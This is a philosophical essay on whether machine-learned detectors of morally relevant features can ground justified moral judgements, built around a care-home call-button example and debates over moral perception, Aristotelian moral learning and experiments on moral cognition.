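# Whether machines that learn to detect morally relevant features can make justified value judgements

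## What a moral detector is and what it would mean to ground a judgement in one

A moral detector is a system that signals when a situation contains something that matters morally, such as an injury, a lie or an unfair share. Engineers now make such systems by training them on examples instead of writing out rules. These "learned detectors" include classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), readouts of the activity inside a neural network, and language models (the programs behind chatbots) when a user asks them to list what matters morally in a story.

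Interest in moral detectors is partly practical. Railton (2020) points out in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that artificial systems increasingly drive vehicles, help with care at home and take part in hiring and firing, and that people would not ordinarily hand such work to someone with no sensitivity to ethical concerns. Moral detectors also recall an older idea, held by several philosophers who follow Aristotle, that a good person more or less sees what a situation requires of her. A machine that has learned to notice the same things seems at first to have a mechanical version of that skill. It is harder to say whether it does, and whether its signals could ever justify a moral judgement, especially without first deciding whether moral values are objective.

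### The call button

Suppose that a care home keeps a written log, and that one entry runs like this:

> Room 14, Tuesday night. Mrs Tanner ate most of her supper and watched the news until nine. The aide filled the water jug, drew the curtains and turned the radiator down. She moved the call button to the windowsill, out of Mrs Tanner's reach. Mrs Tanner asked for the hall light to stay on. Lights out at 9.40.

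Anyone who knows that Mrs Tanner cannot leave her bed unaided will notice the detail about the call button. The supper, the news, the curtains and the room number are irrelevant to whether the aide treated her badly. The radiator is irrelevant on an ordinary night, though it might matter in a hard frost. The entry contains no words of blame, so searching it for "neglect" or "abuse" would turn up nothing.

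Most people would drop the charge against the aide if they also learned that the button was faulty and that an electrician was fitting a new one by the bed. The old button would still be on the windowsill, out of Mrs Tanner's reach, but it did not work, so the aide took nothing from her by moving it. People might then ask who was looking in on her until the new button worked, but that is a different complaint, probably against a different person.

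A *morally relevant feature* is a feature of a situation that counts for or against an act. In the first version of the story, the feature is that a woman who may need help in the night has lost her means of calling for it. A *moral property* is what a moral word ascribes to an act or a person, such as being wrong or being cruel. The feature in the story is a reason to believe that the act has the moral property of being wrong.

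Moral words come in two sorts. *Thin* terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate and do little else, while *thick* terms such as "cruel" and "generous" also describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness. Calling an act selfish means calling it bad in some way, but also saying that the agent gave herself a certain priority over others, so many bad acts are not selfish. The line between thick and purely descriptive terms is not sharp, and it may be vague, for instance, which side "honest" falls on. The difference between describing and evaluating matters when someone chooses the labels for a detector. People who disagree about what good care is can still agree on whether a button is within reach, but they cannot label entries for "neglect" without some view of what residents are owed, and a detector trained on those labels will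 reflect that view.

Moral properties also depend in some way on the other facts. Philosophers call the minimal form of this dependence *supervenience*, which means that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second embezzlement could match the first in the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what he did with the money and everything that followed, and yet be right. (It is hard to say exactly what "some other way" covers. "Natural" differences are the usual candidate, but philosophers do not agree on what makes a difference natural.) A similar principle applies to people's attitudes, and says that anyone who treats two otherwise identical cases as morally different is making a mistake.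 Someone who blames the aide in the first version of the story and excuses her in the second does not make this mistake, because the state of the button differs.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes supervenience as a pattern in which properties vary together. Critics worried early on that such a pattern might only indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determining relation itself. So supervenience guarantees that two situations with different moral verdicts differ in some other way, but it doesn't help identify that difference. It also applies to situations, not to descriptions of them. The log entry could read exactly the same on a night when the button worked and on a night when it didn't, even though the two nights would differ morally. A detector that has only the record cannot tell them apart, however well its makers trained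 it.

### Detecting, perceiving, judging, acting

A smoke alarm shows how detecting differs from perceiving and judging. When smoke enters its chamber, a current changes and a horn sounds. The alarm *detects* smoke in the sense that its signal correlates with smoke closely enough for people to rely on it. It does not *perceive* smoke, since nobody supposes that smoke looks or smells like anything to it. Nor does it *judge* that the house is on fire or that the family ought to leave, and burnt toast will also set it off. If it is wired to a sprinkler, it can act on the smoke, still without judging anything.

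Even bare detection requires more than a signal that appears at the right moments, because the signal may be tracking something else. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for the components of language models. Given the words "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong" as the next word. Researchers can find the components responsible by copying their activity from one prompt into a slightly different one and checking whether the answer changes. They may still not know whether a component responds to moral content, to normative judgement of any kind, or only to a cue word. In the care home, a detector trained on the logs might similarly have learned to respond to the word "reach".

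Perceiving, in the ordinary sense, involves experience. A night nurse who walks into room 14 sees the button on the windowsill, and perhaps sees that Mrs Tanner is stranded. Philosophers disagree about whether she could also literally see that something wrong has happened.

To judge that the aide acted wrongly is to take a position that can be mistaken and that ought to respond to further reasons. When the nurse learns of the fault, her judgement changes, although the scene and the feature she noticed in it stay the same. Some writers require much more than this for moral judgement or moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and then to produce judgements that fit the context. It adds that present language models do not have moral competence if the term is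 reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

Acting is also separate from judging. The nurse may be sure that the aide did wrong but say nothing, out of tiredness or fear of an argument. A thermostat, by contrast, acts on what it detects without judging anything. Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, uses the thermostat to mark the point at which a system is too specialised for it to make sense to say that it does the morally right thing.

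The literature does not always distinguish these, most often when it uses the term *moral sensitivity*. Railton includes in sensitivity both detecting ethically relevant features and responding appropriately to them. For Graff, it is the practical skill of recognising which features are relevant and how they are relevant, which already involves some judgement. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses the term most narrowly, for the ability to identify the morally relevant features in noisy, unfiltered information. This usage suits detectors best because it leaves open what the system or its user then concludes or does.

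Even in the narrow sense, detecting morally relevant features is a substantial ability. *Discerning What Matters* complains that the usual tests give a model a clear dilemma with the relevant features already highlighted. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, adds that a system must determine which aspects of a situation are relevant before it can apply any norm, and that nobody has a general method for doing this. Test designers list the features they can think of, and the test covers those. An example from Graff suggests why such a list would be hard to finish. Whether a healthcare robot should alert a patient's family depends, he says, on things like whether the patient seems able to decide for himself and whether the family is overbearing, and a family can be overbearing in many different ways.

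### Three things that grounding might mean

To ground a judgement is to provide its justification, not merely to cause or predict it. The distinction matters because learned detectors are most obviously good at prediction. A program might predict very accurately that a panel of nurses will condemn the aide without showing whether they should. *Discerning What Matters* argues that current evaluations confuse predicting judgements with justifying them. It cites 2022 work by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making fundamental moral errors that people rarely make.

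(Metaphysicians also use "grounding" for the relation between a fact and whatever makes it obtain. In that sense the aide's leaving Mrs Tanner without help might ground the wrongness of what she did. The detector's signal certainly does not: the act would be just as wrong if nobody ever ran the log through a program.)

The weakest claim for a detector is that it supplies evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that one log entry in a hundred describes a resident left with no way to call for help, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of those entries and 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 entries it will flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the remaining 9,900. The chance that a flagged entry is a bad one is therefore 90 in 585, or about 15 per cent, up from 1 per cent before the flag. That makes the flag worth a manager's time, but it is evidence only that the feature is present. Concluding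 that "the aide acted wrongly" takes a further step, and the faulty button shows how that step can fail even when the detector has made no error.

A much stronger claim is that detection fully justifies the judgement, so that someone who relied only on the signal would be entitled to conclude that the aide did wrong. This seems too strong, since one extra fact changed the verdict. But the alternative, in which general principles do all the justifying, is also incomplete. Railton observes that even people who agreed on the fundamental principles of ethics would need a great deal of understanding to apply them: to tell what counts as a harm in a given case, or when the conditions of a promise have eroded so far that it no longer binds. The principles do not contain that understanding. If something like trained recognition has to provide it, then detection may be part of any justification, including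 those that seem to rely on principles alone.

A good record would not establish the strong claim either. Graff notes that a system may have done the right thing so far only because its non-moral programming happened to match what morality required. He wants it to get things right across a range of new situations and to show signs that its choices come from a reliable capacity. In people, one such sign is that they can cite appropriate moral reasons.

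One could also claim that detection gives moral words their meaning. This looks most plausible for thick terms. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must, on pain of inconsistency, accept that it is rude. If she was right, a detector for that kind of offence would track the condition that "rude" stands for. The common reply is to run the same argument on a word whose values one rejects. From "this is an overt sexual display" it would follow that the display is lewd, and so bad in a way, yet people can consistently accept the description and refuse the condemnation. For a thin word like "wrong", there is no description that most people would accept even as a starting point. This question about meaning is separate from the main question about learned detectors, which concerns evidence and justification. Someone can ask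 whether a flag supports the judgement that the aide did wrong without analysing what "wrong" means.

### What moral values might be

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what, if anything, makes a moral judgement correct. Its main positions fit into a line each, at the price of some roughness:

- Realism: moral facts exist objectively, so that if the aide did wrong, she did so whatever anyone thinks about it.
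- Response-dependence: for an act to be wrong is for it to draw a certain response, such as disapproval, from suitable people in suitable conditions.
- Constructivism: facts about what people believe, desire or choose settle which judgements about what they ought to do are correct, and no prior, independent moral reality does, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* puts the contrast.
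- Expressivism: someone who calls the act wrong expresses an attitude towards it and does not describe it as having a property.
- Error theory: she does describe it as having a property, and what she says is untrue, because nothing has that property.

*Metaethical neutrality* means taking no side among these views. A neutral account may still be able to say something useful about justification, though this is not obvious, because the two subjects are partly separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* defines anti-realism as the denial that moral properties exist objectively, and notes that this leaves open whether people are justified in making moral judgements. Realism doesn't guarantee justification either, since everybody could be wrong about moral facts that do not depend on what people think. The two subjects are still connected, because under the entry's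 definitions error theorists, and those who deny that moral judgements aim at truth, are also sceptics about moral knowledge.

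## Whether people literally perceive moral properties

The night nurse who walks into room 14 might naturally say later that she saw at once that something was wrong. Her use of "saw" is little evidence that she literally perceived wrongness, because people also say they "see" that an argument fails, which they do not do with their eyes. Philosophers dispute whether the wrongness of the act can be part of what the nurse perceives through her senses, as the colour of the curtains is.

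In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) use the term "contentful moral perception" for the view that a virtuous person's experience can represent moral properties along with shape, colour and pitch. Roughly, an experience represents a property if the experience is accurate only when the thing perceived has that property. Hardly anyone doubts that perception tells people about the world, so if people could perceive wrongness, explaining how they know about it would not require a special faculty. Moral inquiry would also start from experience rather than armchair reflection, a contrast that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* draws between this view and some of its rivals.

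### Seeing a wrong deed and seeing its wrongness

Robert Audi has argued at length that people can literally perceive the wrongness of an act. *Moral Perception Defended* (Audi 2015) starts from the undisputed point that seeing a wrong act is not the same as seeing its wrongness. If the aide in room 14 did wrong by moving the call button, a dog could see the wrong act without seeing its wrongness, just as someone can look at a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty. Seeing *that* the act is wrong is different again, because it requires a concept of wrongness, which the dog lacks. Audi thinks people may sometimes perceive wrongness before they have formed any belief about it. He imagines a small child who sees a babysitter slap a sibling and is upset in a way that she is not when the sibling stubs a toe and cries just as hard. The child may already sense that something should not be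 done, though she could not yet say or think that it is wrong.

On Audi's account, people perceive moral properties by perceiving other things. He compares this with action. A man greets a friend by raising his hand, but he does not raise his hand by doing anything further. Similarly, he sees a tree by seeing its colours and shapes, but he does not see those by seeing anything else. Someone who watches a man slash the tyres of another person's car sees the wrong by seeing the slashing. She also needs to know whose car it is and have some grasp of what it means to destroy someone else's property. Audi holds that this is still seeing, although it is less basic than seeing a shape.

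Audi thinks her experience differs from the dog's because it includes a felt response, such as disapproval, revulsion or a sense that the deed does not fit the situation, which fuses with her sight of the features that make the deed wrong. He does not think this response pictures wrongness the way a visual impression pictures a tree. He therefore thinks that people who object that wrongness has no look are asking for something moral perception does not require, and nobody expects the wrongness of an overheard lie to have a look either.

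It is debatable whether this makes Audi a supporter of the contentful view. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, thinks it does not, because Audi claims only that people perceive moral properties by perceiving the non-moral features on which those properties depend. But Audi also says that the experience has a moral element, and that it represents the wrongdoing by representing those features. Either way, his work is the best place to start, because anyone who holds the contentful view can use his answers to the usual objections.

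One of those objections concerns causation. Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, quotes the philosopher Justin McBrayer's version of it. To perceive a property, a person must be in suitable causal contact with it. People are never in such contact with moral properties, so they cannot perceive them. Audi replies by weakening the first premise. When he recognises his friend Rosaria at an airport, he does so through the colours and shapes that act on his eyes. The property of being Rosaria does not act on them. In the same way, the slashing of the tyres acts on the observer's eyes, and its wrongness need not have a separate effect. Audi leaves open whether moral properties ever cause anything.

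Audi also compares perceiving wrongs with perceiving anger, which people see in a red face and a raised voice. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the red face is an effect of the anger, while the slashing makes the act wrong. He answers that people can know a thing either through effects that mark it or through causes that guarantee it. But what the nurse can see in room 14 guarantees very little, since a faulty button looks just like a working one. Väyrynen raises a similar worry, that the full basis of a moral property is usually complicated and that parts of it, such as social and historical facts, may not be perceptible at all. Audi can reply with the more modest position he takes elsewhere in the paper, that the visible features need not be conclusive as long as their connection with the wrong is not accidental. That seems right about ordinary perception too, since a good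 actor can fake anger. But it means that the nurse's perception, if it is one, could be corrected by facts she cannot see.

### Whether the perceiver must already know some ethics

Some critics grant that moral perception may happen and deny that it could be where moral knowledge comes from. Faraci, in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*, develops this line with a couple called Norm and Vera. A bus cuts them off on the road, Vera scowls, and Norm sees that she is angry. Perhaps he really perceives her anger. But unless he is telepathic, he perceives it only because he sees the scowl, and he gains knowledge from the scowl only because he already knows that Vera scowls when she is angry. Faraci argues that moral perception must work in the same way. With the revisions that he makes along the way, and counting mistaken perceptions as perceptions, his argument comes to this:

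1. Suppose that someone's perception of X rests on an experience of something else, Y, and that the two experiences differ in what they are like to have. Then her perception gives her knowledge of X only if she already knows of some connection between X and Y.
2. If she goes on perceiving X whenever she has the experience of Y, even when X is absent, and the two experiences differ in what they are like, the best explanation is that her perception of X rests on her experience of Y.
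3. People go on perceiving moral properties whenever they have certain non-moral experiences, even when the moral properties are absent.
4. Moral experiences differ from non-moral ones in what they are like.
5. So moral perception gives knowledge only to people who already know of connections between moral and non-moral properties.

An experimenter can test the third premise by staging a fake wrong, since supervenience means that he cannot remove an act's wrongness without changing something else about it. Faraci uses a case of Gilbert Harman's in which a passer-by sees some youths set fire to a cat. (Harman used it for a different purpose, to question whether moral facts explain anything.) If the cat were a machine and the flames a hologram, the passer-by would still see the act as wrong. Much the same would happen in the care home if the nurse walked in on a training exercise with an actress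 in the bed.

The bus example shows why Faraci needs the fourth premise. A motorcyclist inside a convincing cardboard bus would fool Vera, yet it sounds odd to say that she needs background knowledge connecting buses with certain shapes and colours. Faraci explains this by suggesting that having an experience of those shapes and colours may simply be having an experience of a bus. If seeing suffering were likewise already an experience of wrongness, his argument would fail. He doubts that it is, because someone without empathy could apparently take in everything about the burning cat, including its pain, without it striking him as wrong. Faraci admits that this is not decisive. Philosophers who think that the meaning of "wrong" ties it to some natural property, such as causing suffering, could reject the premise.

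If the argument works, the next question is how people know the connections, which Faraci calls "moral bridge principles" (for example, "causing suffering is wrong"). If they know them by reflection alone, the knowledge isn't perceptual. They might instead have perceived wrongness and suffering together many times and generalized. But each of those earlier perceptions would have needed its own bridge principle, and the regress has to stop somewhere. Faraci concludes that at least the most fundamental principles must have a source other than perception. This leaves room for moral perception, even moral perception that gives knowledge, but only in people who have learned some ethics in another way.

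In *Moral Perception Defended*, Audi in effect rejects the first premise when he answers a similar complaint from Robert Cowan, though he does not discuss Faraci by name. A person can be sensitive to the features that make acts wrong, he says, without believing any principle that connects those features with wrongness. A child who sees a stabbing may have grounds for thinking that the attacker is doing wrong before she has any general belief about stabbings. Justification depends on whether the process behind the perception is good enough, for instance by being reliable.

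Faraci finds the first premise highly intuitive, and supports it by suggesting that a reliable perception with no background knowledge behind it would be as mysterious as telepathy. The child's reaction does not seem mysterious in that way. Her upbringing may have shaped it, and if that upbringing was sound, it is no accident that she recoils from stabbings and not from handshakes. A reliable history might therefore play the role that Faraci gives to knowledge. However, Audi's reply leaves the child unable to tell from what she sees whether her upbringing was sound, and a child with a bad one would have reactions that felt no different. So even if Audi is right, the perception's authority depends on something outside it.

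Faraci's account also fits badly with a case he takes from Sarah McGrath. Alice believes, on the authority of scripture, that homosexuality is wrong. She gets to know the two men next door and gradually comes to think that there is nothing wrong with their relationship. None of the principles she accepts would let her conclude this. Faraci replies that she would have changed her mind in the same way if the neighbours had been two straight actors practising for a part. This shows that her new view rests on what she observed of them. But if it amounts to knowledge, then on his account she must already have known a principle that permitted the relationship, while sincerely believing ones that condemned it. People may know things in this way, but that is a lot to assume. Toribio reports that Werner has since defended what he calls a "pure" version of the contentful view, on which moral perception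 does not depend on moral beliefs at all.

### Fast inference as the simpler explanation

Väyrynen goes further and questions whether people have moral perceptions in the contentful sense at all. He grants that beliefs and moods can change how things look, which philosophers call "cognitive penetration", and that people may perceive quite complex properties, such as being a pine tree. But he argues that moral properties are still poor candidates for being perceived.

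Väyrynen's argument depends on separating a whole experience from its perceptual part. Someone who hears strange noises in a dark forest and feels frightened has an experience that includes both the noises and the fear, but they hear only the noises. He agrees that burning the cat strikes people as wrong, and that this changes what their whole experience is like. The disagreement is over whether the wrongness belongs to the perceptual part.

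To test this, he compares two people who see the cat. Norma is horrified, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex lacks affective empathy, but he recognises the cat's distress from its behaviour and uses the moral norms he knows to work out that the act is bad. Their non-moral perceptions and their verdicts are the same, but their experiences differ. A defender of the contentful view can say that only Norma's experience represents badness.

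On Väyrynen's alternative explanation, Norma believes, as most people do, that causing pointless suffering is wrong. Training and habit have led her to think an act is bad as soon as she sees it cause such suffering, without any conscious reasoning. The same beliefs have shaped her emotions, so she feels horror at the same time, and the whole experience seems seamless. He calls the step from seeing to thinking an implicit inference, or some other habitual transition in thought, and it may just be recognising a pattern that she couldn't describe. Everyone already has to accept that people make such transitions and have such emotions, whereas the claim that perception has moral content is an additional assumption.

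A physicist's experience makes the explanation more plausible. Marie sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and says that she can just see a proton going by. After years of practice, she responds immediately and reliably, with a feeling of conviction. But her visual experience need not represent protons, and trained judgement that has become habit seems enough to explain her response. Väyrynen's wine example is closer to the moral case because it involves evaluation. A winemaker says that he classifies a wine as fine based on the various qualities he tastes in it, while a connoisseur says that he can taste the fineness. Both are good at picking out fine wine. It would be strange to credit only one of them with an extra perceptual power, since they more likely differ in how quickly and pleasurably they classify the wine.

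People also have moral reactions when there is nothing to perceive. A street child's poverty can strike someone as bad when they see a photograph of it, imagine it or read about it. The manager who reads the log from room 14 the next morning may be as struck by the call button as the nurse was, though she sees only handwriting. If the manager can react this way without moral perception, and the nurse seems to be using the same ability, it is hard to see why the nurse would need moral perception.

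Väyrynen also compares how people check what they see with how they check their moral reactions. Someone who suspects that her eyes are deceiving her looks again from closer up, or takes a ruler to the lines. This seldom helps with wrongness, and the nurse would learn nothing by looking harder at the windowsill. A person who doubts her moral reaction tries to imagine the situation from another point of view, or searches for a relevant fact she has overlooked, which is how people check a thought. This evidence is weaker than the rest, though, because someone who wonders whether a friend is really angry may also learn more by asking than by looking harder.

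Audi had faced the charge of hidden inference before, in Väyrynen's earlier commentaries on his work. He accepts that a belief can be inferential without conscious reasoning if it rests on another belief, but he denies that perceptual beliefs rest on others in this way. Background beliefs may help cause a perception without being the perceiver's grounds for it. The two disagree, then, about whether Norma's general belief about suffering supports her verdict or only helped cause it, and she could hardly settle that by examining her own experience. Who is right may not matter much for justification. Väyrynen holds that if unjustified beliefs shape a perception, whatever someone concludes from it is unjustified too, and because Audi appeals to a reliable process, his view also requires examining what produced the reaction.

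### Attention without moral content

Vance and Werner offer a more modest account, which they call "attentional moral perception". They claim that the mechanisms of perceptual attention tend to be sensitive to whatever makes a moral difference in a situation, and that this sensitivity appears in what people attend to in experience. They also claim that these patterns of attention influence moral thinking, so that a change in what people attend to can change their judgements and decisions.

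The features that make a moral difference are usually non-moral, and they vary with the situation. If a driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the colour of the light matters morally. In most other situations, redness makes no moral difference. A witness with well-tuned attention notices that the light is red, and on this view she need not see any wrongness.

Vance and Werner think attention is enough to explain what is special about a good person's perception. In a case they borrow from Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands near them with two full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Attention explains the difference without assuming that Joan experiences any moral property. It can also explain why some people recognise that a situation calls for moral thought before they apply any theory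 to it, and why they make fewer mistakes about things like suffering.

Toribio doubts that the evidence is about perception. In one of the experiments that Vance and Werner rely on, Gantman and Van Bavel showed people words at the threshold of awareness, and they correctly identified moral words more often than non-moral ones. Toribio argues that cognitive processes mostly explain such results. Her own account focuses on which information, perceptual or not, comes most readily to a person's mind. She thinks prejudice works in the same way, except that it organises the information around social categories when it should not. If she is right, Joan still has her skill, but part of it lies outside the perceptual system.

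Hutton's *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (*Philosophies*, 2023) makes a more damaging objection. Hutton accepts that attention explains what Joan does. But philosophers also wanted moral perception to explain how people know that anything is right or wrong, and attention gives people only non-moral facts. Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable, but she can't tell from that fact alone that she ought to stand up, so she needs some other way of becoming aware of moral properties.

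Hutton adds that attention cannot explain why an experience sometimes overturns a person's moral beliefs. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that social progress could justify the death penalty. Then he watched an execution in Paris and became certain that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine does, so paying close attention to the details should not have changed his mind. One could reply that knowing a fact is different from having it vividly in view, and that people may give a fact its proper weight only when they attend to it. But then what changed was the weight Tolstoy gave to the death, and attention alone does not determine how much weight a death should have.

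Hutton himself proposes that emotions make people aware of moral properties. On his account, Tolstoy's horror at the execution presented it to him as wrong, contrary to his beliefs, and emotions also direct people's attention in the first place. He concedes that upbringing gives some people unfitting emotions, such as hostility towards harmless sexual preferences. He answers, in part, that a person alert to signs that an emotion is unfitting can still form mostly true beliefs from the emotions that remain. On this answer, emotions are trustworthy only when combined with a good deal of other judgement.

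### Seeing particular people

Both views treat moral perception as picking out either a moral property or a feature that bears on one. Philosophers influenced by Iris Murdoch, who wrote *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), see it more as an imaginative grasp of a particular person. Väyrynen, alluding to Murdoch, mentions people who learn to see behaviour that had seemed unrefined as refreshingly simple, or behaviour that had seemed undignified as spontaneous. The behaviour has not changed, and the observer need not have missed any feature of it, but she now understands the other person better. Väyrynen thinks both sides of his dispute can accept such cases, and they do not show that moral properties appear in experience. They do suggest that someone could register every relevant feature of Mrs Tanner's evening and still have a poor idea of what it was like for her to lie there without the button.

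### What each view would ask of a machine

Audi holds that any perception involves some appearance in consciousness. A machine that perceived wrongness in his sense would therefore need experience, and that experience would need to include a moral element, such as felt disapproval, integrated with its perception of the relevant features. Accurate flags on log entries would not be evidence of such experience, since a system could produce them without any experience.

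The attentional view requires much less, although Vance and Werner state it for creatures with perceptual experience. They say a thing has phenomenal salience when it stands out in someone's conscious experience, and functional salience when a system prioritises it in processing and is more likely to use it in thought and action, which can happen without awareness. If functional salience is enough, a machine needs only to be selectively tuned to morally relevant features and to have that tuning influence its judgements. A detector that flagged the call button and ignored the curtains would have the tuning. Hutton's objection would apply to it as it does to Joan, because flagging the button would not show that moving it was wrong.

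Väyrynen's account falls in between. It doesn't require perception to have moral content, but the habitual step from "she cannot reach the button" to "that is wrong" depends on existing moral beliefs, and a machine would need something that served the same function. A follower of Murdoch would ask for an understanding of Mrs Tanner herself, and five lines in a care-home log give a reader very little basis for one.

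## How people learn to notice what matters morally

Philosophers disagree about what happens when the night nurse sees the call button on the windowsill, but they tend to agree that she had to learn to react to it. Audi's defence of moral perception relies on a sound process behind the reaction, and Väyrynen's rival explanation relies on training and habit. Someone on her first night in a care home might fill the jug, say good night and leave without thinking about the button. The oldest account of what she has yet to learn comes from Aristotle, who compared becoming good with learning a craft. Psychologists have since tested parts of this account, and several of their best-known findings have not held up.

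### Learning to see what a situation calls for

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just things, much as they become builders by building. He adds that practice makes bad builders as well as good ones, which is why a learner needs a teacher. The learner also needs the right feelings, since someone who enjoys what he ought to find painful will go on doing it whatever anyone tells him. Aristotle thinks a young person can be an excellent geometer but not wise about what to do, because that sort of wisdom concerns particular situations, and only experience makes people familiar with them. He advises listening to what experienced people think even when they can't prove it.

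John McDowell gave this account its best-known modern form in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). In his view, a kind person does kind things because she reliably recognises that the situation calls for them, not by luck or blind habit. He is therefore willing to call the recognition knowledge and the ability behind it a sort of perceptual capacity, though Audi and Väyrynen dispute whether it is perception proper. He then argues that this ability must cover more than kindness. Doing what one resident would like may be unfair to another, and a person who could not see the unfairness would sometimes get kindness wrong too. The ability therefore has to take in everything that bears on what to do, and McDowell doubts that any set of rules could replace it.

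McDowell would deny that two aides could see exactly the same thing in room 14 if only one of them put the button back. The aide who leaves it there knows that Mrs Tanner cannot reach it, but her wish to get home clouds her view of what that fact requires. A fully virtuous aide would not count the walk across the room as a reason at all, so she would not weigh it against Mrs Tanner's safety. This account is demanding because it makes noticing and caring parts of a single ability, whereas moral sensitivity in the narrow sense does not require caring.

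Lawrence Blum, in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994), distinguishes perceiving what matters in a situation from judging what to do about it, and thinks that perceiving involves several different capacities. In one of his cases, an administrator called Theresa accepts that the company must make allowances for her subordinate Julio, who has a painful leg condition. But she cannot grasp how the pain affects his work, so she offers him less than he needs, and another principle would not help her. In another case, a white man called Tim is relieved when a taxi stops for him, and may realise only later that the driver passed a black woman and her daughter to reach him. If he works this out while still in the taxi, he does so by drawing on what he knows about how some drivers treat people, not by seeing anything new.

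The comparison with a craft is weakest on feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with very different views of expert intuition, agreed in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) that it deserves trust only where the environment offers regular cues and the expert has had long practice with feedback. One of their examples is nurses in intensive care for newborns, who can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before the blood test comes back. The test then shows whether the nurse was right. The aide has no comparable test of whether she wronged Mrs Tanner. If Mrs Tanner falls in the night, the aide will learn that the button mattered, and she will probably check every windowsill from then on. But on most nights nobody falls, and Mrs Tanner may not like to complain, so a careless aide can go on for years without thinking she has done anything wrong. Her colleagues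 might correct her, but if they all put the buttons on the windowsill too, they will teach new staff to do the same.

### How quickly people register harm

Practised skills are usually fast, so speed is one thing to look for. In 2012 the neuroscientists Jean Decety and Stephanie Cacioppo recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults watching people being harmed, either accidentally (by a stray golf club, for example) or intentionally. Activity differed between accidental and intentional harm after 62 milliseconds in a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about others' intentions. Differences followed at 122 milliseconds in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and at 182 milliseconds in part of the frontal lobe. In the University of Chicago's *Moral evaluations of harm are instant and emotional, brain study shows*, Decety says the data strongly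 support the idea that working out intention comes first in moral thinking.

Sixty-two milliseconds is barely long enough for a signal from the eye to reach the back of the brain. *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation* (2024) criticises earlier work for using few participants and for choosing in advance which electrodes and moments to examine, which can bias the results. The study therefore tested 66 adults and used a statistical procedure to identify the relevant moments from the data. Participants saw deliberate harm, accidental harm and neutral actions, and had only to say whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. Brain responses to harmful and neutral scenes differed at about 170 and 250 milliseconds, while responses to deliberate and accidental harm differed only at about 400 milliseconds. If that is right, people register that someone is hurt before they register whether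 the harm was deliberate, the reverse of the order Decety reported. However, *Early detection of intentional harm in the human amygdala* reports recordings from inside the brain that favour an early response to intention, though such recordings come from very few people.

An experiment by Marine Buon and colleagues, reviewed in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, also suggests that taking intention into account requires more mental effort. Adults judged characters who had hurt someone deliberately, hurt someone by accident, or merely been present when someone got hurt. Under normal conditions, they gave the most weight to intention and excused the accidents. When they had to repeat a stream of speech aloud while judging, they gave more weight to who had caused the harm and judged the accidents harshly. So the nurse's quick reaction to the button may well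 be a response to Mrs Tanner's plight alone. Finding out why the aide moved it, and weighing that reason properly, would take time and undivided attention.

People can also misperceive causation. Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez (2018) showed people simple displays of an ambiguous car collision that ended with someone injured. Small, irrelevant changes elsewhere in the display could create the illusion that one car had caused the accident, and people's moral judgements shifted accordingly, without their knowing why. Changing the timing by a few milliseconds altered the effect, and interfering with the way people process motion removed it. This is good evidence that vision supplies some of the material for moral judgement. Here it supplies a morally relevant feature, that one car caused the injury, but not the wrongness. If vision gets that feature wrong, the moral judgement based on it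 will be wrong too.

In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) drew a bolder conclusion from the word experiment that Toribio questions, arguing that moral concerns affect what reaches awareness. They flashed strings of letters on a screen, masked them, and asked people whether each had been a word. The experiment paired moral words such as "kill" and "should" with non-moral words such as "die" and "could", and the two lists matched in length and frequency. People recognised the moral words more accurately only when the timing made the words hard, but not impossible, to see.

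Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, ran the same kind of experiment with words about fashion, and "pajamas" and "stiletto" popped out as well. They argue that related words bring each other to mind. Someone who has just read "victim" and "punishment" is readier for "guilty", whereas a list of unrelated words gives no such help. The advantage would then come from memory and have nothing to do with morality. Their later paper, *Cognition does not affect perception*, extends the criticism to many other supposed effects of belief and desire on sight. Gantman and Van Bavel answer that they cannot get excited about a notion of perception that leaves out attention, inference and expectation. That is a reasonable point about the word "perception", but it does not address the fashion result. If fashion words pop out too, the original result shows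 nothing special about moral concern, however one defines perception.

Differences between people are harder to explain by the choice of words in an experiment. In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, moral words produced a larger early brain response than neutral ones, but only in participants who cared more about harm and care. The groups did not differ in this way for disgusting words. *Automatic detection of moral information* found that people's brains responded early to an immoral stimulus that interrupted a series, even when it was irrelevant to their task, but not to a moral one. Both results fit the idea that people's attention is tuned to what they care about, though neither shows that experience tuned it. The experiments also differ greatly from the case of room 14, where the log entry contains no moral words and noticing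 the button depends on knowing what a call button is for and that Mrs Tanner cannot get up.

### Helpers, hinderers and babies

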